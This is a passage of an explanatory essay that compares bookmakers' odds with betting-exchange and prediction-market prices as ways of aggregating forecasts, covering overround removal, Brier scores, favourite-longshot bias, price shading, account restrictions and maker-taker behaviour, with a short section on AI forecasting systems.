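# Dealer-Set Prices versus Exchange Prices as Models for Aggregating AI Forecasts

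## What are dealer-set prices and exchange prices, and how are probabilities read from them?

A dealer quotes prices and takes the other side of every bet itself. A bookmaker, for example, posts odds on a football match or an election, accepts stakes from the public and pays the winners out of its own money. On a betting exchange, customers bet against each other, and the operator only pairs them up and holds the stakes. Betfair, the largest betting exchange, deals mostly in sport. Kalshi and Polymarket, known as prediction markets, work the same way and also cover politics, economic figures and much else.

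Anyone can convert a dealer-set price or an exchange price into a probability, but the arithmetic differs slightly between the two, and so does who pays when the probability is wrong. England's World Cup qualifier against Serbia at Wembley on 13 November 2025 shows both differences.

### The bookmaker's price

On the day of the match, the bookmaker Paddy Power offered 1-4 on England, 9-2 on the draw and 10-1 on Serbia, according to Racing Post's *England vs Serbia predictions, team news, betting tips, odds and Bet Builder*. These are fractional odds, which give the profit relative to the stake. At 1-4, a winning bettor makes £1 for every £4 staked. Decimal odds are easier to calculate with and give the total payout per £1 staked, including the stake, so Paddy Power's prices become 1.25, 5.5 and 11.

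A bet at decimal odds of D breaks even if it wins a fraction 1/D of the time. The inverse of the odds is therefore a first stab at a probability, and for this match the inverses are 0.800, 0.182 and 0.091. They add up to 1.073. Exactly one of the three results must happen, so true probabilities would add up to 1. The excess, 7.3 percentage points, is the overround, and it is how the bookmaker gets paid. (Some writers use "overround" for the whole sum, 107.3%.)

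The usual way to remove it is to divide each inverse by the sum, which gives implied probabilities of 74.6% for England, 16.9% for the draw and 8.5% for Serbia. The economist Whelan (2026), in *Basics of Betting Markets*, derives this method from a simple model in which a bookmaker estimates a probability p for each outcome, chooses a profit margin m, and quotes odds of D = (1 − m)/p. If m is the same for every outcome, the inverses add up to 1/(1 − m), and dividing by that sum recovers each p exactly. The sum also gives the margin, here 1 − 1/1.073, or 6.8% of the money staked.

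These numbers come from one firm at one moment. Three days earlier, a rival bookmaker, Spreadex, quoted 3/10, 17/4 and 9/1 on the same match in its *England v Serbia Preview & Betting Odds* (2025). The same arithmetic gives England a 72.6% chance of winning.

### The exchange's price

Betfair's customers set the prices for England. The exchange displays an order book, which lists the offers that customers have posted and nobody has yet accepted. *Betting Exchanges and Prediction Markets* (Whelan, 2026) reproduces the book for this match a few hours before kick-off. A customer could back England (bet on a win) at 1.29, with €15,759 available at that price, or lay England (bet against a win) at 1.30, with €20,472 available. Bookmakers seldom offer lay bets.

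These odds are equivalent to prices for a contract that pays €1 if England win. Backing at 1.29 means buying the contract for 77.5 cents, and laying at 1.30 means selling it for 76.9 cents. The 0.6-cent gap is the spread. People usually read the exchange's probability from the midpoint, 77.2 cents, though using the price of the last trade is also common.

| Outcome | Paddy Power odds | Inverse | Implied probability | Betfair back / lay | Midpoint probability |
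|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | 1.25 | 80.0% | 74.6% | 1.29 / 1.30 | 77.2% |
| Draw | 5.5 | 18.2% | 16.9% | 6.2 / 6.4 | 15.9% |
| Serbia | 11 | 9.1% | 8.5% | 14.0 / 14.5 | 7.0% |
| Sum | | 107.3% | 100.0% | | 100.1% |

(The lay price for Serbia follows from Whelan's figure of 99.4% for the sum of the inverse lay odds.) The midpoints need almost no scaling to add up to 100%. The inverse back odds add up to 100.8%, or about 101.6% after Betfair's 2% commission on winnings. Bookmakers' margins on the same match ranged from 4.7% to 8.5%.

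Every trade has a maker, who posted the offer, and a taker, who accepted it. The taker gets the bet at once. A maker who wants 1.30 on England instead of 1.29 gets better odds if someone accepts, but has to queue behind the €20,472 already posted at that price and may never be matched. The spread exists because people on each side are holding out for better odds, and no broker collects it.

New information can move exchange odds without anyone deciding what the new odds should be, whereas a bookmaker's odds stay the same until the firm or its software changes them. Whelan imagines that England's team sheet comes out an hour before kick-off without Harry Kane and Declan Rice. On the exchange, bettors quickly take the standing offers to back Serbia at odds of 13 and above, other makers cancel theirs, and within seconds the best odds left are 12.

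Prediction markets quote the contract price directly, so a price of 25 cents means 25% without any conversion. Polymarket, however, displays the midpoint of the best bid and the best ask, so a bid of $0.34 and an ask of $0.40 appear as 37%, although nobody can buy or sell at that price. If the spread is wider than ten cents, the site shows the last trade instead, which may be old in a quiet market. A 37% with a six-cent spread is much less precise than Betfair's 77.2%, but the displayed percentage doesn't include the spread.

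The meaning of an exchange price is also less obvious than that of a bookmaker's price. In Whelan's simplest model, everyone bets the same amount and the price settles where backers and layers are equal in number, so it reflects the median belief. If the median bettor thinks a team has a 50% chance, odds of 3 attract more backers than layers, and the odds drift down towards 2. Other assumptions about how much people stake lead to other averages of their beliefs. In every version, the price results from disagreement among bettors and may not match any participant's own forecast.

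### Where scaling goes wrong

The bookmaker's and the exchange's probabilities differ most, in proportion, on Serbia. If Betfair's midpoints were right, a bettor at Paddy Power would have expected to lose about 3.5p in the pound on England, 13p on the draw and 23p on Serbia. Dividing by the sum assumes that the margin falls evenly across the outcomes, and on these figures it did not.

Economists call this pattern the favourite-longshot bias, which Whelan's *Risk Aversion and Favorite-Longshot Bias in a Competitive Fixed-Odds Betting Market* defines as higher loss rates on longshots (unlikely winners) than on favourites. Prices with this bias overstate the chances of unlikely outcomes and understate those of likely ones. Proportional scaling shrinks all the inverse odds by the same factor, so it removes the overround but not the bias. An 8.5% taken from a bookmaker's odds is therefore probably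 too high, if anything. A bookmaker may have commercial reasons to post such a price whatever its own forecast.

### Calibration and the Brier score

England won 2–0, but one result cannot show whether 74.6% or 77.2% was the better forecast, because checking probabilities requires many events.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Suppose a forecaster answers twenty yes-or-no questions, giving 80% to ten of them and 30% to the other ten. If eight of the first ten events happen and three of the second ten, the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. A colleague who ignores the details and gives 55% every time, because eleven in twenty such events tend to happen, is also perfectly calibrated. But 55% is the base rate, the overall frequency of the event, so the colleague's forecasts don't distinguish the more likely events from the less likely ones.

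The Brier score separates the two. It is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. On the England match, Paddy Power's implied 74.6% scores (1 − 0.746)², or 0.065, and Betfair's 77.2% scores 0.052. If England had not won, the scores would have been 0.556 and 0.596, so Betfair's more confident forecast would have scored worse. Over the twenty questions, the first forecaster averages 0.185 and the colleague 0.2475.

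The score also gives a forecaster no reason to misreport. Someone who believes the probability is q but reports p expects a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on p, and the first is zero only when p = q. Statisticians call any rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

The same algebra splits the average score into parts, in a decomposition that *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) credits to Murphy in 1973 and that *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives step by step:

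Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often events given that probability happened, so zero means perfect calibration. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events into groups with different frequencies. Uncertainty depends only on how evenly the outcomes divide, so no forecaster can change it. Both forecasters above have a reliability of zero and face an uncertainty of 0.2475. The first has a resolution of 0.0625, and the colleague has a resolution of zero.

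Calibration alone can favour the worse forecaster. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, with a separate question on whether each will become Pope. Giving each cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the rest. This forecaster is less well calibrated because one in five of the front-runners won, rather than the predicted one in ten. The Brier score, where lower is better, correctly favours the better-informed forecaster, at about 0.0085 against 0.0099.

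One weakness of the Brier score is that its average mostly reflects the questions that were close to even. A forecaster who always quotes the correct base rate b expects a score of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 for coin-flip questions but only 0.0475 for events that happen 5% of the time. Paleka and colleagues give an example with fifty questions of each kind. A forecaster with perfect foresight on the rare events and no skill on the coin flips scores 0.125. A forecaster who has no skill on the rare events but averages 0.15 on the coin flips scores about 0.1 and looks better. A fair comparison of a bookmaker with an exchange therefore needs the same events, priced at about the same time.

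### Who answers for the price

An accountable price-setter is an identifiable party that publishes a probability and bears a loss, in money or in score, when the probability is wrong. A bookmaker comes close to this. Paddy Power offered the 10-1 against Serbia under its own name. A customer who thought those odds too generous could have bet £100, which would have cost the firm £1,000 if Serbia had won. Anyone who records the firm's odds can check after a season how often its 75% favourites won.

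In practice, a bookmaker's duty to trade is limited. Whelan's lectures on exchanges describe bookmakers profiling customers and banning those who win too much. In account data from operators, Britain's Gambling Commission found restrictions of some kind on 643,779 accounts, 4.31% of those surveyed, as the law firm Wiggin reports. One type of restriction lets a customer stake only a fraction of the desired amount. Almost 60% of the accounts under it could stake a tenth or less, according to Racing Post's *Staking restrictions and account closures*. A firm that limits the customers most likely to know better loses less when its price is wrong.

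A bookmaker can also reduce its loss from a bad forecast by adjusting its odds to the flow of bets until it no longer cares who wins, as the economic consultancy Oxera points out in *At odds with reality?* (2006). With a perfectly balanced book, a bad forecast costs it nothing. Oxera expects most firms to set the opening price by judgement and then follow the flow of money. Bookmakers are therefore accountable for their forecasts to varying degrees, and most accountable for the opening price.

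On an exchange, individual traders bear the losses. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Whelan, 2025) traces single bets on Betfair, and the same steps apply to the England bet. A taker stakes €10 at 1.29, the maker on the other side puts up €2.90, and Betfair holds the €12.90 until the match ends. England won, so the taker collected the €12.90, less a few cents of commission, and the maker lost €2.90. Betfair earns commission from whoever wins and has no stake in whether 77.2% was a sensible probability. Each trader risks money only on their own bet, so no one is responsible for the price itself. Because winning customers cost the exchange nothing, it has no reason to turn away the best-informed bettors.

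### The same two designs with AI forecasters

AI developers have built both arrangements. In one, a single system reads many forecasts and publishes a number. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes such a system, in which AI agents search for evidence and make forecasts, a supervisor agent resolves their disagreements, and a statistical correction adjusts the result. The system resembles a bookmaker but takes no bets, so it has no money at risk and is accountable only if somebody records and scores its forecasts. In the other arrangement, many AI agents trade until a price emerges. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) gave each of three agents some private information and let them trade a contract worth 1 or 0. They traded through an automated market maker, a formula that always quotes a price and moves it after each trade, so they did not have to wait for a trading partner.

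The question is whether dealer-set or exchange prices give better-calibrated probabilities. Betting markets have used both for more than twenty years, while the experiments with AI forecasters are recent and much smaller. The hardest case is a question about AI risk, such as whether an AI system will cause a disaster by some date. Such a question may not settle for decades, if ever, employees of a few companies hold much of the relevant information, and some people may gain more from moving the published probability than they would lose on the bets that move it.

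## Why might a bookmaker post a price that differs from its own forecast?

A bookmaker sets prices to make money, and its most profitable price may differ from its forecast. When customers like one side enough to accept poor odds on it, the bookmaker can offer worse odds than its forecast justifies and still take the bets. This practice is called price shading, and removing the overround does not undo it.

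Many gambling guides describe a firm that balances its book so that it earns the same margin whatever the outcome. Its price would depend on how customers split their money, much as an exchange price does, and hardly at all on its own forecast. Whelan, in *Market Structure and Prices in Online Betting Markets*, objects that firms maximise profit rather than minimise risk. Researchers can test the two accounts against records of how much customers bet on each outcome.

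### Lopsided books

American bookmakers take most football bets against a point spread, which is a handicap on the favourite. If the home team is favourite by three points, a bet on it wins only if the team wins by more than three. A bet on the visitors wins if they win or lose by less than three. Either way the customer stakes 110 to win 100, so the odds imply that each side has a 50% chance of beating the handicap. The bookmaker uses its judgement to choose the spread.

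Levitt's *Why are gambling markets organised so differently from financial markets?* (2004) uses data on both the prices and the quantities of bets, whereas almost all earlier studies had only prices. The data come from a contest that an online bookmaker ran during the 2001–02 season of the National Football League (NFL). According to the working-paper version, *How Do Markets Function?* (2002), 285 people each paid $250 to enter and picked five games a week against the spread, making 19,770 picks on 242 games.

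The picks were unbalanced, with almost two-thirds falling on one side in the median game. The more popular side drew between 50% and 55% of the picks in only a fifth of games, compared with nearly two-thirds of games if people had chosen at random. Favourites drew 60.6% of picks overall and 68.2% when they played away. A firm trying to balance its book could easily have allowed for this, since it knows days ahead which team is the favourite and which is at home. Bookmakers did not correct the imbalance later either. The typical spread changed 1.4 times in the five days before a game, and 85% of the changes were half a point.

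Levitt concedes that contest picks are not ordinary bets. The prizes depended on the season's total, every pick counted the same, and entrants had some reason to choose unpopular teams to stand out. Only 100 of the 285 entrants made picks in all seventeen weeks. If a few very rich bettors outside the contest regularly backed underdogs, the bookmaker's real book might have been balanced.

Other data make that unlikely. Paul and Weinbach's *Price Setting in the NBA Gambling Market* used actual betting data from four bookmakers over three NBA seasons. Favourites again drew a disproportionate share of bets, and their share grew with each extra point of the spread. Whelan's *On Estimates of Insider Trading in Sports Betting* (2024) collects further evidence, including court documents showing that illegal bookmakers in New York took large positions on single events. Las Vegas bookmaker Jay Kornegay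 has called the balanced book "a little urban legend".

Uneven books do not prove shading, however, because a bookmaker that posted its own forecast and ignored the flow of money would have them too. If bookmakers do shade their prices, the popular side should beat the spread less than half the time. Levitt could test this on more than the one season because records of results against the spread go back much further. Over 21 seasons and 4,793 games, favourites beat the spread 48.2% of the time, and visiting favourites, the most popular kind of bet, did so only 46.7% of the time. The gap between 48.2% and 50% is small, but it is about two and a half standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

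### What shading earns

Levitt's formula shows why a gap of two percentage points is worth having. Let p be the probability that the favourite beats the spread, f the share of the money on the favourite, and v the commission on losing bets, which is 0.1 when customers stake 110 to win 100. The bookmaker's expected profit, per unit that a winning customer would gain, is

(2 + v)(f + p − 2pf) − 1

Suppose a bookmaker sets a handicap that it expects the favourite to beat 48% of the time, and that out of every 100 customers, each staking 110 to win 100, 65 back the favourite and 35 the underdog. If the favourite doesn't beat the handicap, the bookmaker collects 65 × 110 and pays 35 × 100, a gain of 3,650. If the favourite does, the bookmaker collects 35 × 110 and pays 65 × 100, a loss of 2,650. Weighting these by 52% and 48% gives an expected profit of 626, or about 6.3 for each 110 staked. With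 the same customers and a fair handicap, which the favourite would beat half the time, the expected profit would be 5.0 for each 110 staked. It would also be 5.0 if the money were split equally between the two sides, whatever the true probability.

The bookmaker therefore believes the probability is 48% but posts odds that imply 50%, and the difference raises its profit by a quarter. Levitt's own estimate from the contest picks is a rise from 5.0 to 6.16. Posting such odds adds risk, because the firm loses heavily whenever the popular side wins. But the results of different games are nearly independent, and Levitt estimates that a bookmaker with a book like this would have a losing season less than once in a hundred years.

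The commission also sets a limit on shading. Customers who stake 110 to win 100 must win 52.4% of their bets to break even. If favourites beat the spread 48% of the time, a customer who always bets on the underdog wins 52% of the time and still loses an average of 0.8 per bet. The bookmaker can therefore shade the spread until favourites beat it only 47.6% of the time without giving anyone a profitable bet. Shading on visiting favourites went slightly past this limit. Betting against all of them would have earned an average of about 1.9 per 110 staked over the 21 seasons, but the pattern lasted.

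A forecaster who uses the price as a probability loses little accuracy. If the true probability is 48%, a forecast of 50% raises the expected Brier score by 0.02², or 0.0004.

A dealer can afford to hold lopsided positions only if it forecasts at least as well as its customers do. Levitt looked for contest entrants who could beat the spread and found none. The distribution of their season totals resembled the results of coin tosses, but he had filled in missing picks with simulated tosses, which biases the test towards that result. Past success did not predict future success. He estimated that entrants who had won 60% of their picks so far had a 48.7% chance of winning the next one.

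It is less clear whether the entrants as a group knew something the bookmaker did not. They won 50.1% of their picks, compared with the 49.45% expected from the odds and their preference for favourites. The least popular quarter of picks won only 46.6%. Pooling the entrants' opinions might therefore have improved slightly on the posted price, but neither result was statistically significant once Levitt allowed for the small number of games.

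### Protection against insiders

Spread bets are close to even by design, so they provide no evidence about the favourite-longshot bias, the extra margin on unlikely outcomes seen in Paddy Power's odds on Serbia. In a series of papers in the early 1990s, the economist Hyun Song Shin proposed that bookmakers cut their odds to protect themselves from customers with inside information, and that they have most reason to do so on longshots.

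In Shin's 1992 model, which Whelan sets out, a fraction z of customers are insiders who know who will win. Each of the others is convinced that one competitor will win, and the share who favour each competitor equals its true probability of winning. Everyone stakes the same amount. Suppose the favourite has an 80% chance and z is 5%. If the favourite wins, 81% of the money was on it (the insiders' 5% plus 80% of the rest), and insiders placed about a sixteenth of that. If the longshot wins, only 24% of the money was on it, and insiders placed about a fifth of that. A winning bet on a longshot is therefore much more likely to have come from an insider than a winning bet on the favourite.

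The bookmaker's best response, when something caps its total overround, is to set the inverse of each competitor's odds in proportion to

√(zp + (1 − z)p²)

With no insiders, the expression reduces to p, and scaling the odds recovers the bookmaker's forecast exactly. If the insider share z is 5% and the bookmaker gives the favourite an 80% chance and the longshot 20%, scaling the odds gives 78.6% and 21.4%.

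Researchers have since used the model to estimate from published odds what share of the money insiders bet. For large sets of football and tennis matches, the estimates are between 3% and 6%. Whelan gives good reasons to distrust them. The method assumes that bookmakers make no profit on average, so it treats a high margin as a sign of many insiders. Flutter, which owns Paddy Power, kept 11.8% of the money staked with its British and Irish sportsbook in 2023. Across 84,230 football matches the estimates had a correlation of 0.99 with the overround, and in theory they are positive even when there are no insiders. The implied returns also look too high. Someone who knew the result of one match in ten and bet at random on the others would have earned about 11% per bet, whereas the best-known professional betting firm reportedly aims for 1% to 3%.

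Insiders don't cause the bias in Shin's earlier model, from 1991, either. It comes from the ordinary customers, whose beliefs are random. *Applications of the Monopoly Model* (Whelan, 2026) shows that the ratio between the two payouts in that model doesn't depend on the fraction of insiders. When Whelan gives the ordinary customers more sensible beliefs, insiders add a tiny amount of bias, but a few more insiders make it impossible for the bookmaker to earn a profit.

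These objections concern big matches that thousands of analysts study. Shin was thinking of horse racing, where badly paid stable staff may know that an untried horse is fast. Where bettors often know more than the dealer, his reasoning still gives the dealer reason to post worse odds than its forecast implies, or to offer none.

### Customers who don't shop around

Hegarty and Whelan propose a simpler explanation, in which bookmakers price like any firm with some market power and charge more to customers who care less about price. Suppose Manchester City have an 80% chance of beating Burnley and a draw is impossible. Fair decimal odds are 1.25 on City and 5 on Burnley. An optimistic City supporter who puts the chance at 90% will accept anything down to 1.11, which is 11% below the fair odds. A Burnley supporter who is also ten percentage points too optimistic, and puts the chance at 30%,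 will accept anything down to 3.33, a third below the fair odds. The bookmaker can therefore charge the Burnley supporter much more.

Hegarty and Whelan (2023), in *Disagreement and Market Structure in Betting Markets*, turn this into a formula. Let the customers' beliefs about an outcome spread evenly from p − σ to p + σ, so that they are right on average. At odds of O, a customer bets if their own probability is above 1/O. Ignoring its running costs, the bookmaker expects to keep 1 − pO of each £1 staked, and the number of bets is proportional to p + σ − 1/O. Better odds bring in more bets but earn less on each. The product of the two is largest when

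1/O = √(p(p + σ))

The inverse of the odds is then the geometric mean of the bookmaker's forecast and the belief of its most optimistic customer. With σ at 10 percentage points, the bookmaker offers 1.18 on City and 4.08 on Burnley, 6% and 18% below the fair odds. Scaling the inverse odds to remove the overround gives probabilities of 77.6% and 22.4%, even though the bookmaker's forecast and its customers' average belief are both 80% and 20%.

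Competition removes the effect in this model. If all customers can switch to a rival with better odds, no bookmaker can charge Burnley supporters more than it needs to cover its costs and a normal profit. Every outcome then carries the same margin, so scaling the prices to sum to one recovers the bookmaker's forecast.

Longshots could also pay badly for other reasons, such as people enjoying long odds enough to pay extra for them. Hegarty and Whelan therefore looked for a prediction that would not follow from such explanations, and found one in draws. If Arsenal and Chelsea are evenly matched, one fan may give Arsenal a 40% chance and another may give Chelsea 40%, but both will give the draw about the same chance. A bookmaker has less to exploit when its customers agree, so it should offer better odds on a draw than on a team with the same chance of winning. If the cause were a taste for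 long odds, the two bets would be equally expensive.

Hegarty and Whelan (2026), in *Market structure and prices in online betting markets*, report that odds on more than 150,000 European matches fit the prediction. Draws often had low loss rates despite their low probability. Hegarty and Whelan chose σ to match the average overround, so the evidence for the model is the pattern across different kinds of bet, not the general level of the margins.

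### One set of matches, two markets

The strongest evidence that competition matters comes from football matches on which bookmakers offer two kinds of bet. One is the ordinary bet on a home win, a draw or an away win. The other is the Asian handicap, which deducts goals from the stronger team's score. If Manchester City play Everton with a two-goal handicap, a bet on Everton wins even if Everton lose by one goal, and the bookmaker refunds all handicap bets if City win by exactly two.

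Hegarty and Whelan (2023), in *Forecasting Soccer Matches With Betting Odds*, the working paper behind a 2025 article, compared the two products on 84,230 matches from 22 leagues, using the average closing odds across many bookmakers. They sorted the ordinary bets into ten groups by implied probability. A $1 bet returned an average of 83 cents in the lowest group, where the implied probability averaged 14%, and 98 cents in the highest, where it averaged 63%. Given the average overround of 6.9%, these returns imply that outcomes priced at 14% happened about 12% of the time, and those priced at 63% about 66% of the time.

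The Asian handicap odds on the same matches showed no such bias. The implied probabilities matched how often bets won, and the average return did not depend on the chance of winning. Whelan, in *Forecasting Soccer Matches with Betting Odds*, a summary of the published article, stresses that the difference appears even when the same bookmakers quote odds on the same games. A dealer sets the price in both markets, so dealing alone does not create the bias. The customers differ, because professional gamblers bet on Asian handicaps and compare odds closely.

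Traditional bookmakers that offer Asian handicaps mostly copy the odds of specialist firms such as Pinnacle and add a larger margin, so their unbiased handicap prices may reflect the specialists' pricing more than any change in their own behaviour.

Handicap bets also include few longshots. The chance of a full payout averaged 26% in the lowest tenth of handicap bets, compared with 14% for ordinary bets. This leaves some room for a rival explanation from Whelan's work on risk aversion. Even competitive bookmakers may shorten the odds on longshots, because wins at long odds make their profits more variable. But Hegarty and Whelan found clearly different patterns of losses at probabilities that both markets cover, which would be hard to explain by risk aversion alone.

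### What happens to customers who win

Specialist bookmakers, which the industry calls "sharp", treat well-informed customers in the opposite way from traditional, or "soft", bookmakers. A sharp bookmaker charges a low margin, accepts bets from professional syndicates and changes its odds in response to them. According to Whelan's account of *Interception*, a 2023 book by Ed Miller and Matthew Davidow, bookmakers limit stakes while a new price is settling, so that they pay little for the information in the first bets. The firm can use each bet from a known winner as evidence to update its own probability.

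A soft bookmaker charges more than a sharp one and restricts winning bettors. In the British regulator's data, which covered almost 15 million accounts, firms had limited stakes on 2.68% of active accounts, as SBC News (2025) reports, and had closed 2.23% for commercial reasons, as SoloAzar reports. Some accounts were in both groups, so the overall restriction rate was 4.31%. InGame reports that 47% of restricted accounts were in profit over their lifetime, compared with 25% of all active accounts. Firms had therefore restricted about 8% of accounts in profit and 3% of the rest.

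More than half of the restricted customers were not in profit, so firms must be considering more than customers' results. Hegarty and Whelan say that bookmakers also target people who appear to seek out the best odds. Restrictions may be becoming more common. Among almost 10,000 bettors who answered a survey for Racing Post's *Betting account restrictions on the rise*, 31.9% reported a restriction in the previous twelve months, up from 25.6% in 2023. People who answer a racing newspaper's survey probably bet more seriously than the average customer.

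Restricting winning customers makes a bookmaker's price less informative in two ways. First, the bookmaker learns nothing more from accounts it closes and has little reason to act on what it learns from accounts it limits. If it accepts £1 of a requested £100, it still learns which side the customer wanted, but it risks only £1. InGame reports that 22% of limited accounts could stake less than 1% of a normal bet. Second, a soft bookmaker that no longer worries about winning customers can shade its odds further from its forecast and forecast less carefully. Hegarty and Whelan report that these firms have moved money from compiling odds to advertising, websites and software that profiles customers.

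Soft bookmakers can ban their best-informed customers and still post fairly accurate odds, because they get information from sharp bookmakers, which accept those customers. Sharp bookmakers sell soft ones forecasts, and anyone can watch the sharp odds move. Bruce compared 51,000 odds from leading bookmakers on 2,132 matches in six European leagues and concluded that interactions between two groups of firms that operate differently carried information from informed bettors into market prices.

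### Dealers beside exchanges

Exchanges put further pressure on bookmakers, because anyone can compare the two prices. Suppose a bookmaker offers 2.10 on a team that a customer can lay on an exchange at 2.00, with 2% commission on winnings. A customer who backs the team for £100 with the bookmaker and lays it for £106.06 on the exchange makes £3.94 whatever the result. *Inter-market Arbitrage in Betting* (Franck, Verbeek and Nüesch, 2013) found that combining bookmakers' odds with an exchange's in this way guaranteed a profit on 19.2% of matches in the top five European leagues.

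If both prices were simply forecasts, so many gaps between them would be strange. Some gaps are deliberate. Hegarty and Whelan note that bookmakers occasionally post generous odds as loss leaders to attract new customers, usually with a cap on stakes, and that these odds do not come from the firm's estimate of the probabilities. Posted odds can therefore be higher than the firm's forecast implies, as well as lower. Few people can make a living from the difference, because soft bookmakers tend to cut off customers who bet only at the best available odds.

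Exchanges are also cheaper. Levitt mentions that TradeSports, a website that matched buyers and sellers, charged a commission of less than 1% of the bet, while bookmakers almost universally charged 10% on losing bets. Dealers have still survived, partly because they provide liquidity. An exchange customer needs someone to take the other side of the bet, whereas a bookmaker will quote odds at any hour on an obscure match. *The liquidity advantage of the quote-driven market* (Flepp, Nüesch and Franck, 2017) found that the bookmaker it studied offered better odds than the exchange when little money was available on the exchange.

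Dealers can also invent bets. Whelan's lectures describe bookmakers advertising combinations, such as Manchester United to win, score more than three goals and score one of them in the second half. Almost all such bets are longshots, so by the reasoning in the Burnley example they have the largest margins, and Whelan's model predicts that firms will spend the most on advertising them.

The dealer's position is weakest where other people know more than it does. Levitt suggests that a bookmaker can hire a few people who forecast football better than its customers, but that no one could do the same for company shares, where inside information keeps arriving. Horse and dog racing have the same problem, and Levitt observes that operators there typically run a pool instead. The pool pays the winners from the losers' stakes, and the operator takes a fixed cut without having to forecast anything.

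## How accurate are exchange prices, and what distorts them?

An exchange, like a racing pool, can run without employing anyone who forecasts. The argument for trusting its prices is that better-informed traders profit at the others' expense, and their trades move the price towards the truth.

Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an event happens costs 50 cents, and one trader has good evidence that the chance is 60%. Each contract bought at 50 cents earns the trader 10 cents on average, so the trader keeps buying until the cheap offers run out and the price nears 60 cents.

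A second effect builds up over many questions, as traders with better forecasts tend to gain wealth and so have more influence on the price. Imagine that only Ana and Ben trade, that they start with equal wealth, and that on every question of a certain type Ana puts the chance at 60% and Ben at 40%. Each bets the share of their wealth that they expect to make it grow fastest in the long run (the Kelly criterion). The price then equals the average of their beliefs weighted by wealth, which is 50 cents at first. If the event happens, Ana's wealth rises by a fifth, Ben's falls by a fifth, and the price on the next question is 52 cents. If these events do happen 60% of the time, the price will typically be about 54 cents after ten questions and almost exactly 60 after a hundred.

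Real bettors do not stake like this. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) reports a median trade of $35 on Kalshi, and Whelan puts the average bet on Betfair at about £13. People who bet similar small sums whatever their confidence gain influence over the price slowly, even when they are right. At the other extreme, traders could put all their wealth on the side they prefer. Charles Manski showed in 2006 that if they do, a price of 50 cents is compatible with an average belief anywhere from 25% to 75%.

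The argument also needs enough informed money, which few Polymarket accounts seem to supply. According to Direct Message News' *Yale study of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts* (2026), Jensen and co-authors at Yale traced the accuracy of Polymarket's prices to about 3% of these accounts, while the majority paid for that accuracy with their losses.

Fees leave some pricing errors uncorrected. Until April 2025 Kalshi charged takers 7% of P × (1 − P) per contract, where P is the price in dollars. At 50 cents the fee was 1.75 cents, so a taker who thought the contract was worth 51 cents had no reason to buy it. Betfair charges winners 20% of annual net profits above £25,000 and 40% above £100,000, though it does not ban them as many bookmakers do. Whelan notes that many successful gamblers stay anyway, because smaller exchanges without the charge have less money available to bet against.

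Finally, some people don't bet for profit. Fans who enjoy backing the home team will knowingly accept a poor price, so the price stays accurate only if enough profit-seekers trade against them.

### Who takes and who waits

On 7 May 2025, six days before the US inflation figure for April came out, Kalshi customers could buy a Yes contract on monthly inflation above 0.3% for 32 cents. They could also buy No for 72 cents, which amounts to selling Yes at 28. Someone who thought Yes was worth more than 32 cents could buy it at once, or bid 28 cents and perhaps never find a seller.

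Bürgi and colleagues model the choice between taking an offer and posting one, using Kalshi's fees from before the end of April 2025. Under those fees, a taker at 32 cents paid about 1.5 cents and a maker paid nothing. They assume that a posted offer finds a taker 60% of the time. A trader who puts the chance at 35% posts, because they expect to make 4.2 cents by posting and 1.5 cents by taking. A trader who puts it at 50% takes, because they expect to make 16.5 cents by taking and 13.2 cents by posting.

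| Trader's own probability | Most profitable action |
|---|---|
| Below 18.5% | Take No at 72 cents |
| 18.5% to 28% | Post a bid for No at 68 cents |
| 28% to 32% | Post both bids |
| 32% to 42% | Post a bid for Yes at 28 cents |
| Above 42% | Take Yes at 32 cents |

Takers therefore hold the most extreme beliefs. If the crowd is right on average, takers are also the most wrong, and they pay the worst prices.

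Takers who back longshots lose the largest share of their money. In Whelan's version for Betfair, the gap between the price a taker accepts and the true probability is about the same number of percentage points for every outcome. If an event has a 10% chance and takers back it at odds that need an 11% chance to break even, they lose about 9% of their stakes on average. The maker on the other side needs to win 89% of the time to break even and wins 90%, so gains about 1% of the money risked. If the event has a 90% chance and takers need 91% to break even, they lose about 1% and the maker gains about 11%.

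Despite these losses, the exchange's midpoint price stays very close to the true probability in this model, even though takers pay too much on both sides.

### Betfair before and during a match

Whelan tested the model on Betfair's records of more than 200,000 football matches from 2022 to 2024. The records include the order book at every second, so he could identify the maker and taker in most trades.

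Whelan found no statistically significant bias in the exchange's last traded prices before kick-off for home wins, draws and away wins across 200,622 matches. An earlier study of 1,004 English Premier League matches found that Betfair slightly overstated the favourites' chances, but Whelan suspects that its sample was too small or unrepresentative. Returns also followed the model. On 902,568 bets placed just before kick-off, takers lost an average of 2.5% after commission, with the largest losses on longshots, and makers gained 0.6%.

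The pattern changed during matches. By 105 minutes after kick-off, about the 87th minute of play, takers who backed the least likely tenth of outcomes were losing about 70% of their money. Makers who backed longshots did almost as badly, so longshots must have been overpriced. Takers who backed strong favourites made small profits. Lionel Page had found the same pattern in 2012 in the last fifteen minutes of American games. He named it the Yogi Berra effect, after the baseball player's line "it ain't over till it's over". Whelan suggests that people betting during a match make hurried judgements, whereas before kick-off they have time to research.

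*Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026), a study of 23 million sports trades on Kalshi, similarly found that calibration was good in the middle of a contract's life but poor in the last ten minutes. Its proposed explanation is different, that traders holding losing positions were buying insurance. The study also found that Kalshi overprices parlays, which are bets on several games at once. A parlay costs more than the product of the prices for the separate games, and the excess grows with the number of games. Bookmakers make large margins on parlays.

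### Cheap contracts on Kalshi

Bürgi and colleagues studied Kalshi from its opening in 2021 to April 2025. They took the last traded price of 46,282 contracts and, where available, the prices at 24-hour intervals over the ten days before closing. Counting both sides of each trade, they had 313,972 prices. They left out contracts with less than $1,000 of trading and markets open for less than a day.

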